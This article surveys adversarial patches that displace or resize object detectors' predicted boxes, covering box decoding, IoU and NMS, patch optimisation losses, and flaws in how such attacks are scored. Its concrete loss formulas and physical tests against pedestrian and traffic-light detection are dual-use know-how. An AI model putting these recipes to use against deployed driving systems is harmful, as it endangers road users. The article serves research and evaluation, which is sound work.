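# Adversarial patches that move an object detector's predicted boxes

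## How an object detector arrives at a box

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding every instance of certain kinds of object in an image and marking where each one is. A detector outputs a list in which each entry has a rectangle (the bounding box), a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. An image classifier does a simpler job, returning one label for the whole image and no position. Vehicle counting, video surveillance and object tracking in video all use detectors, and some of these applications depend on the coordinates as much as on the class.

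An adversarial patch is a visible, confined region of an image, often a printed sticker, with pixels optimised to make a vision model err. Most patches aimed at detectors make the detector miss an object, misclassify it, or report one that isn't there. Some patches let the detector find the object and classify it correctly, but shift or resize its box. How a patch can do this depends on how the detector computes the four numbers that define the box.

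### Candidates on a grid

A convolutional network applies small filters to an image in many successive layers, turning the pixels into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a long list of numbers summarising the image around it. The detector in *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so a photograph of 416 × 416 pixels becomes a grid of 13 × 13 cells.

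A cell's summary depends on pixels well beyond the cell's own 32. In the two networks that Ren, He and colleagues (2015) tested in *Faster R-CNN*, each prediction drew on a window 171 or 228 pixels wide. A sticker can therefore influence the box of an object that it covers only partly or not at all.

The detector starts from several anchors at every grid position. Anchors are reference rectangles of fixed shape, which the YOLO papers also call priors. For each anchor, the network computes a classification output, which scores whether an object is present and what class it has, and a box-regression output, which is four numbers used to move and stretch the anchor to fit the object. The adjusted anchor is a candidate box. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) uses three anchors per cell on each of three grids. For a 416-pixel image, the grids are 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, which gives 10,647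 candidates.

The detector computes class scores and box offsets from the same feature map, and it learns to predict both at the same time. The training loss in Faster R-CNN is the sum of a classification term and a regression term, and the regression term counts only for anchors that overlap a real object well. The network is therefore not trained on where to put a box when there is no object.

### Decoding one box

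On the coarsest YOLOv3 grid, the four regression outputs t_x, t_y, t_w and t_h become a rectangle in pixels like this:

```
centre x = 32 × (c_x + σ(t_x))
centre y = 32 × (c_y + σ(t_y))
width    = p_w × e^(t_w)
height   = p_h × e^(t_h)
```

Here c_x and c_y are the numbers of cells to the left of and above the current one, and p_w and p_h are the anchor's width and height. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The paper gives the centre in grid units, and the factor of 32 converts it to pixels.

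Suppose the best candidate for the car sits in the cell with c_x = 6 and c_y = 7, starts from an anchor of 116 × 90 pixels, and has the outputs 0, 0.4, −0.148 and 0.2. The box's centre is 32 × 6.5 = 208 pixels across and 32 × 7.599 = 243 pixels down. Its width is 116 × 0.862 = 100 pixels, and its height is 90 × 1.221 = 110 pixels. The box runs from 158 to 258 pixels horizontally.

YOLOv3's formulas keep this candidate's centre inside its cell, between 192 and 224 pixels, however extreme t_x becomes. The centre can therefore move at most 16 pixels either way, and a large sideways displacement has to come from a different cell's candidate. Size has no such limit, and adding 0.69 to t_w doubles the width. Redmon and Farhadi tied centres to their cells in 2016 because free offsets had made early training unstable. Faster R-CNN does use free offsets. It computes the centre as x_a + t_x × w_a,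 where x_a and w_a are the anchor's own centre and width, so an output of 1 moves the box one anchor-width to the right. A single candidate can in principle land anywhere in the image.

### Measuring a displacement

The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0.

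Slide a box of width w and height h sideways by s pixels, with s no larger than w. The old and new positions share a strip of area (w − s)h. Together they cover 2wh minus that strip, which is (w + s)h. The height cancels:

```
IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)
```

The IoU equals 0.5 when s is a third of w, so the car's 100-pixel box must move more than 33.3 pixels before its IoU with the original falls below 0.5. After 30 pixels, the IoU is still 0.54. A diagonal shift requires less movement along each axis, reaching 0.5 at about 18.4% of the width and 18.4% of the height.

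Under the older benchmark convention, a detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the human-drawn box exceeds 0.5. The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), builds on that test. For each class, evaluators lower the confidence cutoff step by step and plot precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found). The area under the curve is the average precision, and mAP is its mean over all classes. A box that has slid too far counts as both a false detection and a missed object, so a reader can't tell from a fall in mAP alone whether a box was displaced or the detector missed one object and invented another.

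COCO, a widely used benchmark, averages the score over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A 100-pixel-wide box can shift sideways by only 14.3 pixels at the 0.75 threshold and 2.6 pixels at 0.95. YOLOv3 scores 57.9 at the 0.5 threshold and 34.4 at 0.75, so many of its boxes are imprecise even without an attack. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) had found the same weakness in the first YOLO. They defined a localisation error as a detection with the correct class but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, and such errors outnumbered all the detector's other errors combined.

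Redmon and Farhadi questioned the stricter thresholds, citing a finding that people, even with training, struggle to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. For the 100-pixel box, those values correspond to shifts of 54 and 33 pixels. Whether an error of this size matters surely depends on how the box is used. Someone counting zebras can ignore it, but a system that tracks a car's position from frame to frame can tolerate much less.

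### From ten thousand candidates to one

Most of the 10,647 candidates contain no object, and a score threshold removes them. In the first YOLO, the score was the probability that the box holds an object of the given class, multiplied by the box's expected IoU with the true box. The network has to predict this IoU itself, because there is no true box to compare with when the detector is in use, so a badly placed box can still have a high predicted IoU.

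Several candidates usually remain around each object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes likely duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring candidate, deletes every other candidate of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, then repeats with the rest. Suppose there are three "car" candidates of equal size: the box decoded above with a score of 0.92, a copy 10 pixels to the right with 0.85, and a copy 60 pixels to the right with 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the 10-pixel copy because its IoU with the top-scoring box is 90/110, or 0.82. It keeps the 60-pixel copy, whose IoU is 0.25, so the detector reports two cars.

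Standard non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any others that overlap it enough. It doesn't average their coordinates, so the reported box is exactly the one that scored highest, even if a deleted neighbour was better placed. NMS also makes a patch harder to optimise, because its keep-or-delete decisions pass no useful gradient back to the pixels.

### Two stages, one stage, or no suppression

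YOLO is a one-stage detector. A single pass through the network produces all candidates with their classes, and only the threshold and NMS follow. Faster R-CNN has two stages. Its region proposal network places nine anchors at each position, roughly 20,000 for a 1000 × 600 image, and scores them only as "object" or "not object". NMS at an IoU of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 regions. A second network, taken from *Fast R-CNN* (2015), then classifies the highest-ranked few hundred and adjusts their boxes again.

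Ren and colleagues measured what each output of the proposal stage contributes by switching it off at test time while keeping the second network fixed. With 300 proposals, accuracy was 56.8% mAP. When they used raw anchors as proposals, without regression, it fell to 52.1%. When they removed the scores and picked 100 proposals at random, it fell to 44.6%, compared with 55.1% for the 100 highest-scoring ones. So the final boxes depend on both the scores that select candidates and the regression that shapes them. The design is old but still used, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance among its applications.

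DETR, introduced by Carion and colleagues (2020) in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, uses neither anchors nor NMS. It uses a transformer, an architecture in which every part of the input can influence every other part. The model has a fixed number of output slots, 100 in the published version. Each slot outputs one box, with its centre, width and height given as fractions of the image, and either a class or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, and every unpaired slot is trained to output "no object", which discourages duplicates. Carion and colleagues checked this by adding NMS. It improved the boxes from the first decoder layer, where one slot's output can't yet influence another's, but slightly worsened those from the last layer, where it deleted correct detections. DETR doesn't confine a box to a grid cell, though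 each slot comes to specialise in certain areas and box sizes.

### Patches and how to optimise them

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané et al., 2017) introduced the patch as an attack on classifiers. Most earlier attacks had altered every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. Brown and colleagues replaced only a small part of the image, with no limit on how conspicuous the change could be. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch, printed as a sticker, on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

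The optimisation resembles the training of a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the patch changes. One pastes the current patch onto a training image, runs the model, and reads off the log-probability of the target class. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which tells how that number would respond to a small change in each pixel of the patch. One nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats with another image. Formally, the patch p solves

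```
maximise over p:  E[ log Pr(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]
```

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and E is the average over random choices of all three. (Gradient descent on the negative of this quantity is the same procedure.) Averaging over images is what lets one sticker work in scenes the attacker has never photographed.

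*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this averaging over transformations and named it expectation over transformation (EOT). An image optimised for one view often stops working once the camera moves or the light changes. EOT draws a new sample of conditions at each step and follows the average gradient, so that only patterns that work across the whole range remain. For physical objects, Athalye and colleagues varied distance, angle, lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors. They photographed a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball 100 times each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59%.

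Robustness to a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger perturbation, and the range is only the attacker's approximation of the real world. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an extension of expectation over transformation (EOT) that averages over the region proposals of Faster R-CNN.

All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Under black-box access the attacker can do neither directly, but can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs on many queries, a procedure that the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements. The attacker can also optimise the patch on other models and hope that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues tried this by training a patch on four classifiers and testing it on a fifth. It worked, but the patch had to be fairly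 large to succeed reliably, and the printed version fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

"Adversarial Patch" reports no tests on detectors, but it states the expectation that a detector would label the toaster patch a toaster and that the patch would not affect the rest of the image. The detector's architecture alone makes the second part look doubtful for neighbouring boxes. A candidate's four regression outputs are computed from a window far wider than its cell, so a patch near a car is part of the input used to calculate the car's box. The optimisation also doesn't have to target a class. If an attacker replaces the log-probability of "toaster" with a differentiable function of t_x or t_w, the same gradient steps optimise the patch to change the box's position or width.

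## What counts as a location attack

After a location attack, the detector still reports the object under its correct class but puts the box in the wrong place or gives it the wrong size. A hiding attack leaves the object with no box. A mislabelling attack leaves the box where it was and changes the class, and a fabrication attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there.

The car from the worked example illustrates all four. Its box ran from pixel 158 to pixel 258 across the image. Suppose the detector reports only this box, and someone then lays a patch on the road beside the car. The last column counts errors as mAP does, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

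| Attack | Boxes reported (horizontal extent in pixels) | Count at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | "car", 158–258 | 1 correct |
| Hiding | none | 1 missed |
| Mislabelling | "bus", 158–258 | 1 missed, 1 false |
| Fabrication | "car", 158–258, and "person", 40–70 | 1 correct, 1 false |
| Location | "car", 208–308 | 1 missed, 1 false |

If a patch moves a 100-pixel-wide box 50 pixels sideways, the new box's IoU with the old one is 50/150, or 0.33. If the old box was correct and the evaluation requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the moved box counts as one false positive and one missed object. A correctly placed box that labels a car as a bus produces the same error counts.

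An exact definition needs three conditions:

1. The detector reports at least one box of the object's class that overlaps the object.
2. The position or size of that box differs from the box on the unpatched image by more than a stated tolerance.
3. No box of that class remains at the original position.

The tolerance is needed because any object placed beside a car, adversarial or not, can shift the car's box by a few pixels. The condition about the original position excludes patches that only add a duplicate box, such as a false second "car" box 60 pixels to the right of the unchanged original.

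Requiring the moved box to overlap its original position is a convention, and it leaves some cases ambiguous. If the car's box moves 120 pixels, it no longer touches its old position. The result could be described as a displaced car or as a hidden car plus an invented one, and the detector's output is the same either way. Someone with access to the network could check which candidate produced the box, but a tracking system receives only the coordinates. It seems safest to count such cases separately.

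### A location term in the loss

"Localisation" can refer to a term in the attacker's loss, a change in the detector's output, or one of the reasons mAP falls. None of these guarantees another. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who follows the gradient of a classification loss plus a localisation loss, but its examples of a successful attack are removing and injecting boxes. *LipSSD* (2026), on making detectors more robust, also includes localisation among the components that an attack loss can target. Its examples of the resulting errors are suppressed boxes, false detections, changed labels and slower inference; it doesn't mention moved boxes.

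The same gap appears in an early patch attack on detectors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, first pasted Brown and colleagues' toaster patch into a scene and found that Faster R-CNN still recognised every object. They put this down to the number of targets, since the detector considers roughly 20,000 regions where a classifier makes one decision. Their conclusion was that a patch must attack classification and box regression together. They trained two versions:

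```
untargeted: maximise over P  E[ L(A(x, s, P); true class, true box) ]
targeted:   minimise over P  E[ L(A(x, s, P); chosen class, patch's box) ]
```

As before, A pastes the patch into the image, here at position s, and L is the detector's loss, with its classification and box terms.

The untargeted version rewards any departure from the ground truth. Lowering the score for "car" raises the loss, as does shifting the car's box, and no term in the formula preserves the class. The only location the targeted version specifies is that of the patch. If the patch is in the top-left corner, the optimisation pushes the detector to report, say, a "tv" exactly there and ignore everything else, which combines fabrication with hiding.

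The patches sharply reduced the detectors' accuracy. On Faster R-CNN, mAP fell from 75.10% to 2.90% with the untargeted patch and 0.98% with the targeted one. On YOLO, it fell from 65.70% to a reported 0.00% and 1.85%, respectively. The abstract summarises these results as "below 1%" for both detectors. The 0.00% looks like an error, because the twenty per-class scores listed beside it average 3.4%, though accuracy collapsed either way. None of these figures measures how far any box moved. In the one untargeted example that Liu and colleagues illustrate, YOLO's box around a bicycle shrinks to a dot, but the labels also change to "sofa" and "person", so YOLO no longer detects a bicycle.

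Liu and colleagues trained one of their targeted patches to register as a "bike". Its classification loss fell to almost zero after about 100,000 training steps, but its box loss was still comparatively high after 200,000, and the detector drew odd boxes that didn't fit the patch. They counted the attack as a success and saw no reason to train further, because their purpose was to disable the detector. Optimizing the box loss may still have helped. For "tv", where the box loss converged more easily, mAP fell to 0.98%, compared with about 25% for "bike". Any such help would have come from drawing detections onto the patch.

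A paper's title, like its loss, can wrongly suggest a location attack. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) has the stated aim of pushing the class confidence below the detector's cutoff, so that the detector misses the object. The method uses boxes mainly to decide where to put the perturbation. It adds faint noise, not a patch, inside the boxes that the detector currently predicts. Each step follows the gradient of the sum of the location, objectness and class losses.

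Pham and colleagues' "success attack rate" is the relative fall in mAP, so it doesn't measure how far the predicted boxes move either. Noise computed on the largest YOLOv8 model cut a smaller model's mAP from 33.26 to 2.93, which they report as 91.19% success.

In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) designed a printed poster to go under a traffic light and make a detector report red as green while keeping the predicted box on the light. Their loss therefore includes the detector's own box loss, which penalises any movement of the box. A reader could easily mistake this for a location attack from the presence of a localisation term alone, but here the term serves to hold the box in place.

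Keeping the box in place was hard in physical tests. In digital tests, a patch trained with the box term flipped the label as intended. When printed and placed under a mobile traffic light, it suppressed the red detection without producing a green one, which makes it a hiding attack. A patch trained without the term had an area at its top that strongly activated the detector's "green" response. Some apparent label flips may therefore have been a hidden red light plus a false green detection on the printed patch.

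Pavlitska and colleagues also tested patches on a self-driving research car whose software checks detections against a map. The car filtered out nonexistent lights and treated missing ones as "unknown". At medium distances, patches could make it continue through a red light, although they barely lowered its confidence under a bright, clear sky. Closer than 7 metres, it sometimes switched between detecting red and green, and below 2 metres it consistently detected red again. Adding the box term had not produced successful attacks in this setting.

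### Displaced boxes counted as missing objects

Attack success rates can blur the outcomes as badly as mAP does. A common version is

```
ASR = 1 − (objects still detected correctly) / (all objects)
```

where "correctly" means the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. Applied to the car, this gives 100% for hiding, for mislabelling and for the 50-pixel displacement. It gives 0% for a 30-pixel displacement, because the IoU is still 0.54.

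Some criteria explicitly merge moved boxes with vanished ones. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts a same-class box below the IoU threshold as "object disappearance". Conversely, a vanished box can meet the localisation criterion in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021). Pavlitska and colleagues describe an earlier attack on the traffic-light software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, in which a suppressed detection, a box that missed the light or a wrong colour counted as success. A single percentage from such a test can't show how often the box moved.

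In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present P³A, a patch attack on pedestrian detection for self-driving cars. Eight of the nine earlier patch methods in their comparison were evaluated with mAP, and seven use a loss built only from the detector's scores. Cao and colleagues argue that such patches look more dangerous than they are.

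A detector may break a person into several overlapping boxes, each with an IoU below 0.5 with the ground-truth box, or it may report a single box that covers only part of the person, such as the upper body. In both cases, mAP counts a missed person and at least one false detection, even though the detector has registered somebody.

A patch that attacks only scores can move the reported box without changing any candidate's coordinates. For example, a detector with a confidence cutoff of 0.25 and an NMS threshold of 0.4 might produce two candidates for a car: the usual box, 100 pixels wide with a score of 0.92, and a copy 40 pixels to the right with a score of 0.60. Their IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, so NMS normally deletes the copy. If a patch lowers the usual box's score to 0.20 and the copy's to 0.55, the usual box falls below the cutoff, NMS keeps the copy, and the detector reports the car 40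 pixels to the right. The attacker wanted to hide the car, but the result meets all three conditions for a location attack.

### A stricter test for hiding

Cao and colleagues propose a "practical attack success rate" (PASR), in which a pedestrian counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the pedestrian's original box at all (IoU = 0). An image counts as a success if at least one pedestrian in it is hidden.

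Which patch is better can depend on which of the two kinds of measure is used. Cao and colleagues trained patches on YOLOv3 and tested them on seven other detectors, using photographs of people from COCO. Patches from T-SEA, an earlier method whose loss uses only scores, gave an mAP of 47.77% and a PASR of 38.88%. Cao and colleagues' patches did more damage by mAP, which was 24.27%, but hid somebody completely in fewer images, with a PASR of 31.62%.

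PASR has its own weakness, which is that even patches of random noise scored between 16% and 23%, depending on the detector. This is probably in part because missing one pedestrian makes a whole crowded image count as a success. On Faster R-CNN, random noise scored 23.07% and a T-SEA patch trained on YOLOv2 scored 26.03%, but their mAP values were much further apart, at 82.50% and 53.39%. So the T-SEA patch badly disrupted the boxes but was barely better than noise at making a pedestrian go undetected.

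Cao and colleagues also changed the loss to suit the new measure:

```
minimise over P:  mean over images of
                  max over j [ o_j × s_j × IoU(b_j, b*) ]
```

For candidate j, o_j is the score for containing any object, s_j is the score for "person", and b_j is the box. The reference box b* is the largest person box in the image, and j runs over the ten candidates with the highest combined scores. A candidate with scores of 0.9 and 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 contributes 0.65. Cutting either score to about 0.11, or moving the box until its IoU is 0.1, would reduce this to 0.08.

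With patches trained on YOLOv2, P³A reached a PASR of 47.46% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 26.03% for T-SEA. The loss alone doesn't explain the gain, because P³A also pads some training images to make pedestrians relatively smaller, as they are in footage from a car. In a small physical test, a car drove at about 7 km/h towards a standing person with the patch on a sheet of A4 paper. The detector failed to detect the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 9 frames for T-SEA's patch.

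This loss contains an explicit location term, but its purpose is still to hide people. When Cao and colleagues tried the IoU term alone, it failed to hide the person even in a single image. The optimisation lowered the IoU to around 0.6, but confidence stayed high enough for the detector to keep reporting the person. The result is still a modest success at moving or resizing the box, since a sideways shift of a quarter of the box's width would give an IoU of 0.6. Cao and colleagues don't report whether the box shifted or changed size.

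### When mAP misses the damage

Cao and colleagues' argument against mAP assumes that a car will brake for a badly placed box as it would for a well-placed one. That is plausible for a system that only needs to detect that somebody is ahead, but their road test recorded detections and not how a braking system responded.

The assumption is much weaker where software estimates distance from box size. In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) tampered with a detector's training data so that a visible marker on a car would make the detector draw the car's box too small. This is a backdoor, because the attacker changes the model itself, whereas an adversarial patch exploits a model as it stands. But an attacker using a patch to shrink boxes would want the same output. A smaller box suggests a more distant car, and on the altered images the average error of the distance estimate rose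 from 1.67 to 5.51 metres.

Shahzad and colleagues say that mAP doesn't reflect the attack, but they compared the shrunken predictions with annotations that they had also shrunk. Even with unshrunk annotations, mAP at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 could have failed to show the attack. One of their examples reduces a box's area by 34%. If the smaller box lies entirely inside the true one, the IoU is 0.66, so the prediction still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, though not at 0.75.

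The paper's own success rate is the share of predicted boxes whose height is closer to the attacker's intended height than to the true one. This measure suits a location attack because it tests for a particular change and not just for any error. However, the reported 96% is calculated only over predictions that already match the intended box with an IoU of at least 0.6, so it excludes cars that the detector missed altogether.

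### What to measure

For each attacked object, an experimenter can compare the box before the patch, with centre (x, y), width w and height h, with the box after it, marked by primes:

```
horizontal displacement = (x′ − x) / w
vertical displacement   = (y′ − y) / h
change of size          = w′ / w  and  h′ / h
```

The sign of each displacement gives its direction. For the car in the table, the horizontal displacement is +0.5, the vertical displacement is 0 and both size ratios are 1. Dividing displacements by the box's dimensions makes them comparable between near and distant objects, although a system that works in pixels or metres will also need the displacements in those units.

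IoU is useful alongside these numbers but can't replace them. The car's IoU would still be 0.33 if the box had moved 50 pixels to the left, or if it had stayed centred and shrunk to a third of its area. Software that decides whether a car is in the lane ahead may need to respond in opposite ways to a left shift and a right shift.

Evaluations of location attacks should include a separate figure for the share of all attacked objects for which the detector still reports an overlapping box with the correct label. Vanished and mislabelled objects should stay in the denominator and appear as separate outcomes. Otherwise, a patch that hides nine cars and moves the predicted box of the tenth could get a perfect score based only on the remaining box.

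To check whether the original box is gone, evaluators have to compare it with every predicted box of the correct class, not only the displaced one, and take the highest IoU. If that value is still 0.95, the patch has probably added a duplicate. If it is 0, the detector has either lost the object or placed its box completely clear of the old position, so evaluators also have to report the number of remaining boxes and their coordinates.

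All of these results depend on the detector's settings. In one of Pham and colleagues' images, after 90 steps of noise, the detector reported nothing at a confidence cutoff of 0.50 but still reported objects, though inaccurately, at 0.25. Papers should therefore report the cutoff and the NMS threshold with their results, and include a control using a random patch of the same size in the same place.

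## Two ways to move a predicted box

A detector that uses NMS reports the coordinates of whichever candidate near an object has the highest score. An attacker can corrupt those coordinates in two ways. The attacker can change the boxes that the candidates predict, for instance by raising t_x for the car's candidates until their boxes shift to the right. The attacker can also change only the scores, so that a candidate whose box was already badly placed outscores the accurate one.

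### What to push the coordinates towards

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the region proposal network, the first stage of Faster R-CNN. Many detectors share this stage, so noise that spoils its proposals should harm whatever network comes after it. Their loss has two terms, and the attack minimises the sum:

```
label loss = Σ_j z_j × log(s_j)
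shape loss = Σ_j z_j × [ (Δx_j − τ)² + (Δy_j − τ)²
                       + (Δw_j − τ)² + (Δh_j − τ)² ]
```

For candidate j, s_j is the score for containing an object, and Δx_j to Δh_j are the four regression offsets (t_x to t_h in the decoding formulas). The switch z_j is 1 if the candidate scores above 0.4 and has an IoU above 0.1 with a real object, and 0 otherwise. The label loss lowers scores, and the shape loss pushes all four offsets towards τ, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000.

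In Faster R-CNN, an offset of 1 moves a box by an anchor-width, so no offset will get near the target of 100,000, and the target only sets a direction. Multiplying out one bracket gives τ² − 2τΔx + Δx². The first term is constant, and for offsets of ordinary size the last is negligible next to the middle one. Minimising the shape loss is therefore almost the same as maximising Δx + Δy + Δw + Δh, which pushes boxes right and down and makes them larger.

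Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) objected to this target in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*. They argue that an attack limited to small parts of an image can't stretch boxes across all of it, so the shape loss never stops producing gradient, and that this gradient is large enough to outweigh the classification term. The formulas support the claim about size. The shape loss changes by about 200,000 per unit of offset, while the label loss changes by at most 2.5 per unit of score for the candidates it covers. The ratio could differ at the pixels, because both gradients must first pass through the network. The claim that the gradient never stops is less secure, because z_j drops a candidate from the sum as soon as its IoU with every real object falls to 0.1.

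Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, had already replaced the constant target with the true box:

```
shape loss = exp( − Σ_j z_j × [ (Δx_j − Δx̄_j)² + (Δy_j − Δȳ_j)²
                              + (Δw_j − Δw̄_j)² + (Δh_j − Δh̄_j)² ] )
```

The barred values are the offsets that would fit the true box exactly. Minimising this loss pushes the predicted offsets away from those values in any direction. Li and colleagues expected this to work better than pushing the predictions towards a constant.

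The attack therefore magnifies whatever error each box already has. A squared difference grows fastest in the direction in which the box is already off, so a box that sits 2 pixels too far right is pushed right, and one that sits 2 pixels too far left is pushed left. A perfectly placed box isn't pushed. The exponential also makes the gradient shrink as the boxes move. Once the sum in the brackets reaches 5, the factor in front of the gradient is below 0.01. This doesn't matter when the attacker uses only the shape loss, because the algorithm rescales every step to the same length. But if the attacker adds classification terms, they dominate the gradient as the shape term shrinks. That may be why, on the detector FSSD with a VGG16 network, the shape loss alone lowered mAP further (to 31.8%) than the full three-part loss did (33.5%).

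Neither of these losses lets the attacker choose between left and right for a particular car. The loss in LDAP, the attack that Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does:

```
location loss = Σ_i w_i × R_x(i),   with w_i = IoU(b_i, b_t)
```

R_x(i) is the horizontal offset of candidate i, b_i is its box, and b_t is the box of the object under attack. Minimising the sum makes the offsets more negative, which in the usual convention moves the boxes left, and maximising it would move them right. Zhu and colleagues were concerned that a self-driving car could mistake a bus directly ahead for one in the left lane and drive into it.

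Sun and colleagues instead went directly for the overlap. For each of the N objects that the detector finds in the clean image, their "bounding box drifting loss" takes the highest IoU between the original box B_i and any box B′_k in the attacked image:

```
drifting loss = (1/N) × Σ_i  max over k of IoU(B_i, B′_k)
```

For a sideways shift of s pixels, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s), and its slope is −2w/(w + s)². With the car's 100-pixel-wide box, each pixel of movement lowers the IoU by 0.02 at the start, 0.011 after 33 pixels and 0.005 just before the two boxes separate. Past 100 pixels, the IoU stays at 0, so its gradient is also 0.

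Sun and colleagues wanted the IoU loss to stop contributing gradient once a box has cleared its old position, because they regard the attack on that box as finished. The remaining gradient then comes entirely from their classification term. This loss is poorly suited to an attacker who wants a car to appear in a certain lane, since IoU doesn't measure the direction in which a box moves. Hiding the object also minimizes the loss, because an object with no box left gives the lowest possible value, 0.

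### Every candidate near the object has to move

Suppose an attack moves only the car's top-scoring candidate, by 50 pixels to the right. The copy with a score of 0.85, which sat 10 pixels to the right of the original, is now 40 pixels to the left of the moved box. Their IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, which is below an NMS threshold of 0.5, so NMS keeps both boxes and the detector reports two cars. The attack fails because the copy is still a correct box, almost exactly where the detector first placed the car.

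An attack on the coordinates therefore has to move the whole cluster. Li and colleagues give equal weight to every candidate that passes their cutoffs, which were an IoU above 0.1 and a score above 0.4 in their 2018 attack, and an IoU above 0.5 and a score above 0.1 in their 2019 attack. Zhu and colleagues thought equal weights were wasteful because many of those candidates are already inaccurate. Their weight w_i is three times as large for a candidate with an IoU of 0.9 as for one with an IoU of 0.3.

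Zhu and colleagues compared this IoU weighting with two alternatives. Against Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, with a 10% limit on patch area, attacking only the most confident candidate succeeded in 9.55% of images, attacking all candidates equally in 30.81%, and weighting them by IoU in 60.93%. The single-candidate attack left patches in poor positions because the most confident candidate kept changing during the optimisation. Against YOLOv3, with a 6% limit, equal weights did nearly as well as IoU weights (60.24% and 63.75%). These comparisons used only the hiding version of LDAP. The same instability should affect a location attack, but these results don't measure by how much.

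For each object, the drifting loss acts on one box at a time, the one with the highest remaining overlap. When that box moves away, the box with the next-highest overlap receives the gradient.

YOLOv3 also makes boxes harder to move, because each candidate's centre must stay inside its grid cell. The centre can move at most 32 pixels on the coarsest grid, and less on the finer ones. A horizontal shift alone must exceed a third of the box's width to bring the IoU below 0.5, so it can't do this for boxes wider than 96 pixels.

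Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report successes on YOLOv3. For wide objects, the box must have changed size, been replaced by another cell's candidate, or disappeared. Their pictures of attacked cars fit this, since some boxes shrank and others had one edge pulled to the side. The loss has no width term, but the network computes all four offsets from the same features, so a patch that strongly changes one offset will also change the others.

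### Did the boxes move?

The 2018 results come from the label loss and shape loss combined, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage came from displaced boxes. The example pictures include both a person the detector no longer finds and a correctly labelled object with a misshapen box. On 3,000 COCO photographs, the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 network fell from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Four other versions of Faster R-CNN fell to between 10.5% and 17.3%, while random noise lowered mAP by less than one point. The mAP of R-FCN, a detector whose weights the attack never used, fell from 60.1% to 47.0% when Li and colleagues added together the noise computed for five other networks.

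The 2019 experiments are more informative because they test the shape loss by itself and measure mAP at two IoU thresholds. Losing a detection lowers mAP at both thresholds, whereas shifting its box slightly lowers mAP only at the stricter one. The table below covers 6 of the 13 detectors, and each cell gives mAP in per cent at 0.5 and then at 0.7.

| Detector and network | No attack | Class loss only | Shape loss only |
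|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 62.4 / 48.7 | 50.7 / 38.8 | 51.2 / 38.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 70.0 / 60.0 | 38.3 / 30.1 | 42.3 / 27.2 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 48.3 / 37.0 | 36.9 / 26.4 | 31.0 / 18.0 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 46.6 / 30.4 | 35.7 / 23.1 | 26.9 / 15.4 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0 / 36.0 | 40.0 / 28.5 | 33.9 / 20.7 |
| RFB, ResNet-50 | 48.9 / 40.3 | 36.2 / 27.4 | 43.7 / 38.4 |

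At the 0.5 threshold, the shape loss did more damage than the class loss on 8 of the 13 detectors. At 0.7, it did more damage on 12, all except RFB with ResNet-50. We would expect this pattern if the shape loss mostly displaced boxes and the class loss mostly removed or relabelled them. This evidence is indirect, but it is better than any single mAP figure could provide.

Li and colleagues conclude that the shape loss works less well on two-stage detectors because the second stage adjusts the proposals again and can partly undo the attack. This explanation makes sense because their attack targets only the first stage, but their results only partly support the conclusion. At the 0.5 threshold, the shape loss removed on average 29% of the original mAP from the five two-stage detectors and 30% from the eight one-stage detectors, with a looser noise limit on the one-stage models. The difference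 appears only when the shape loss is compared with the class loss, which was stronger on four of the five two-stage detectors but on only one of the eight one-stage detectors.

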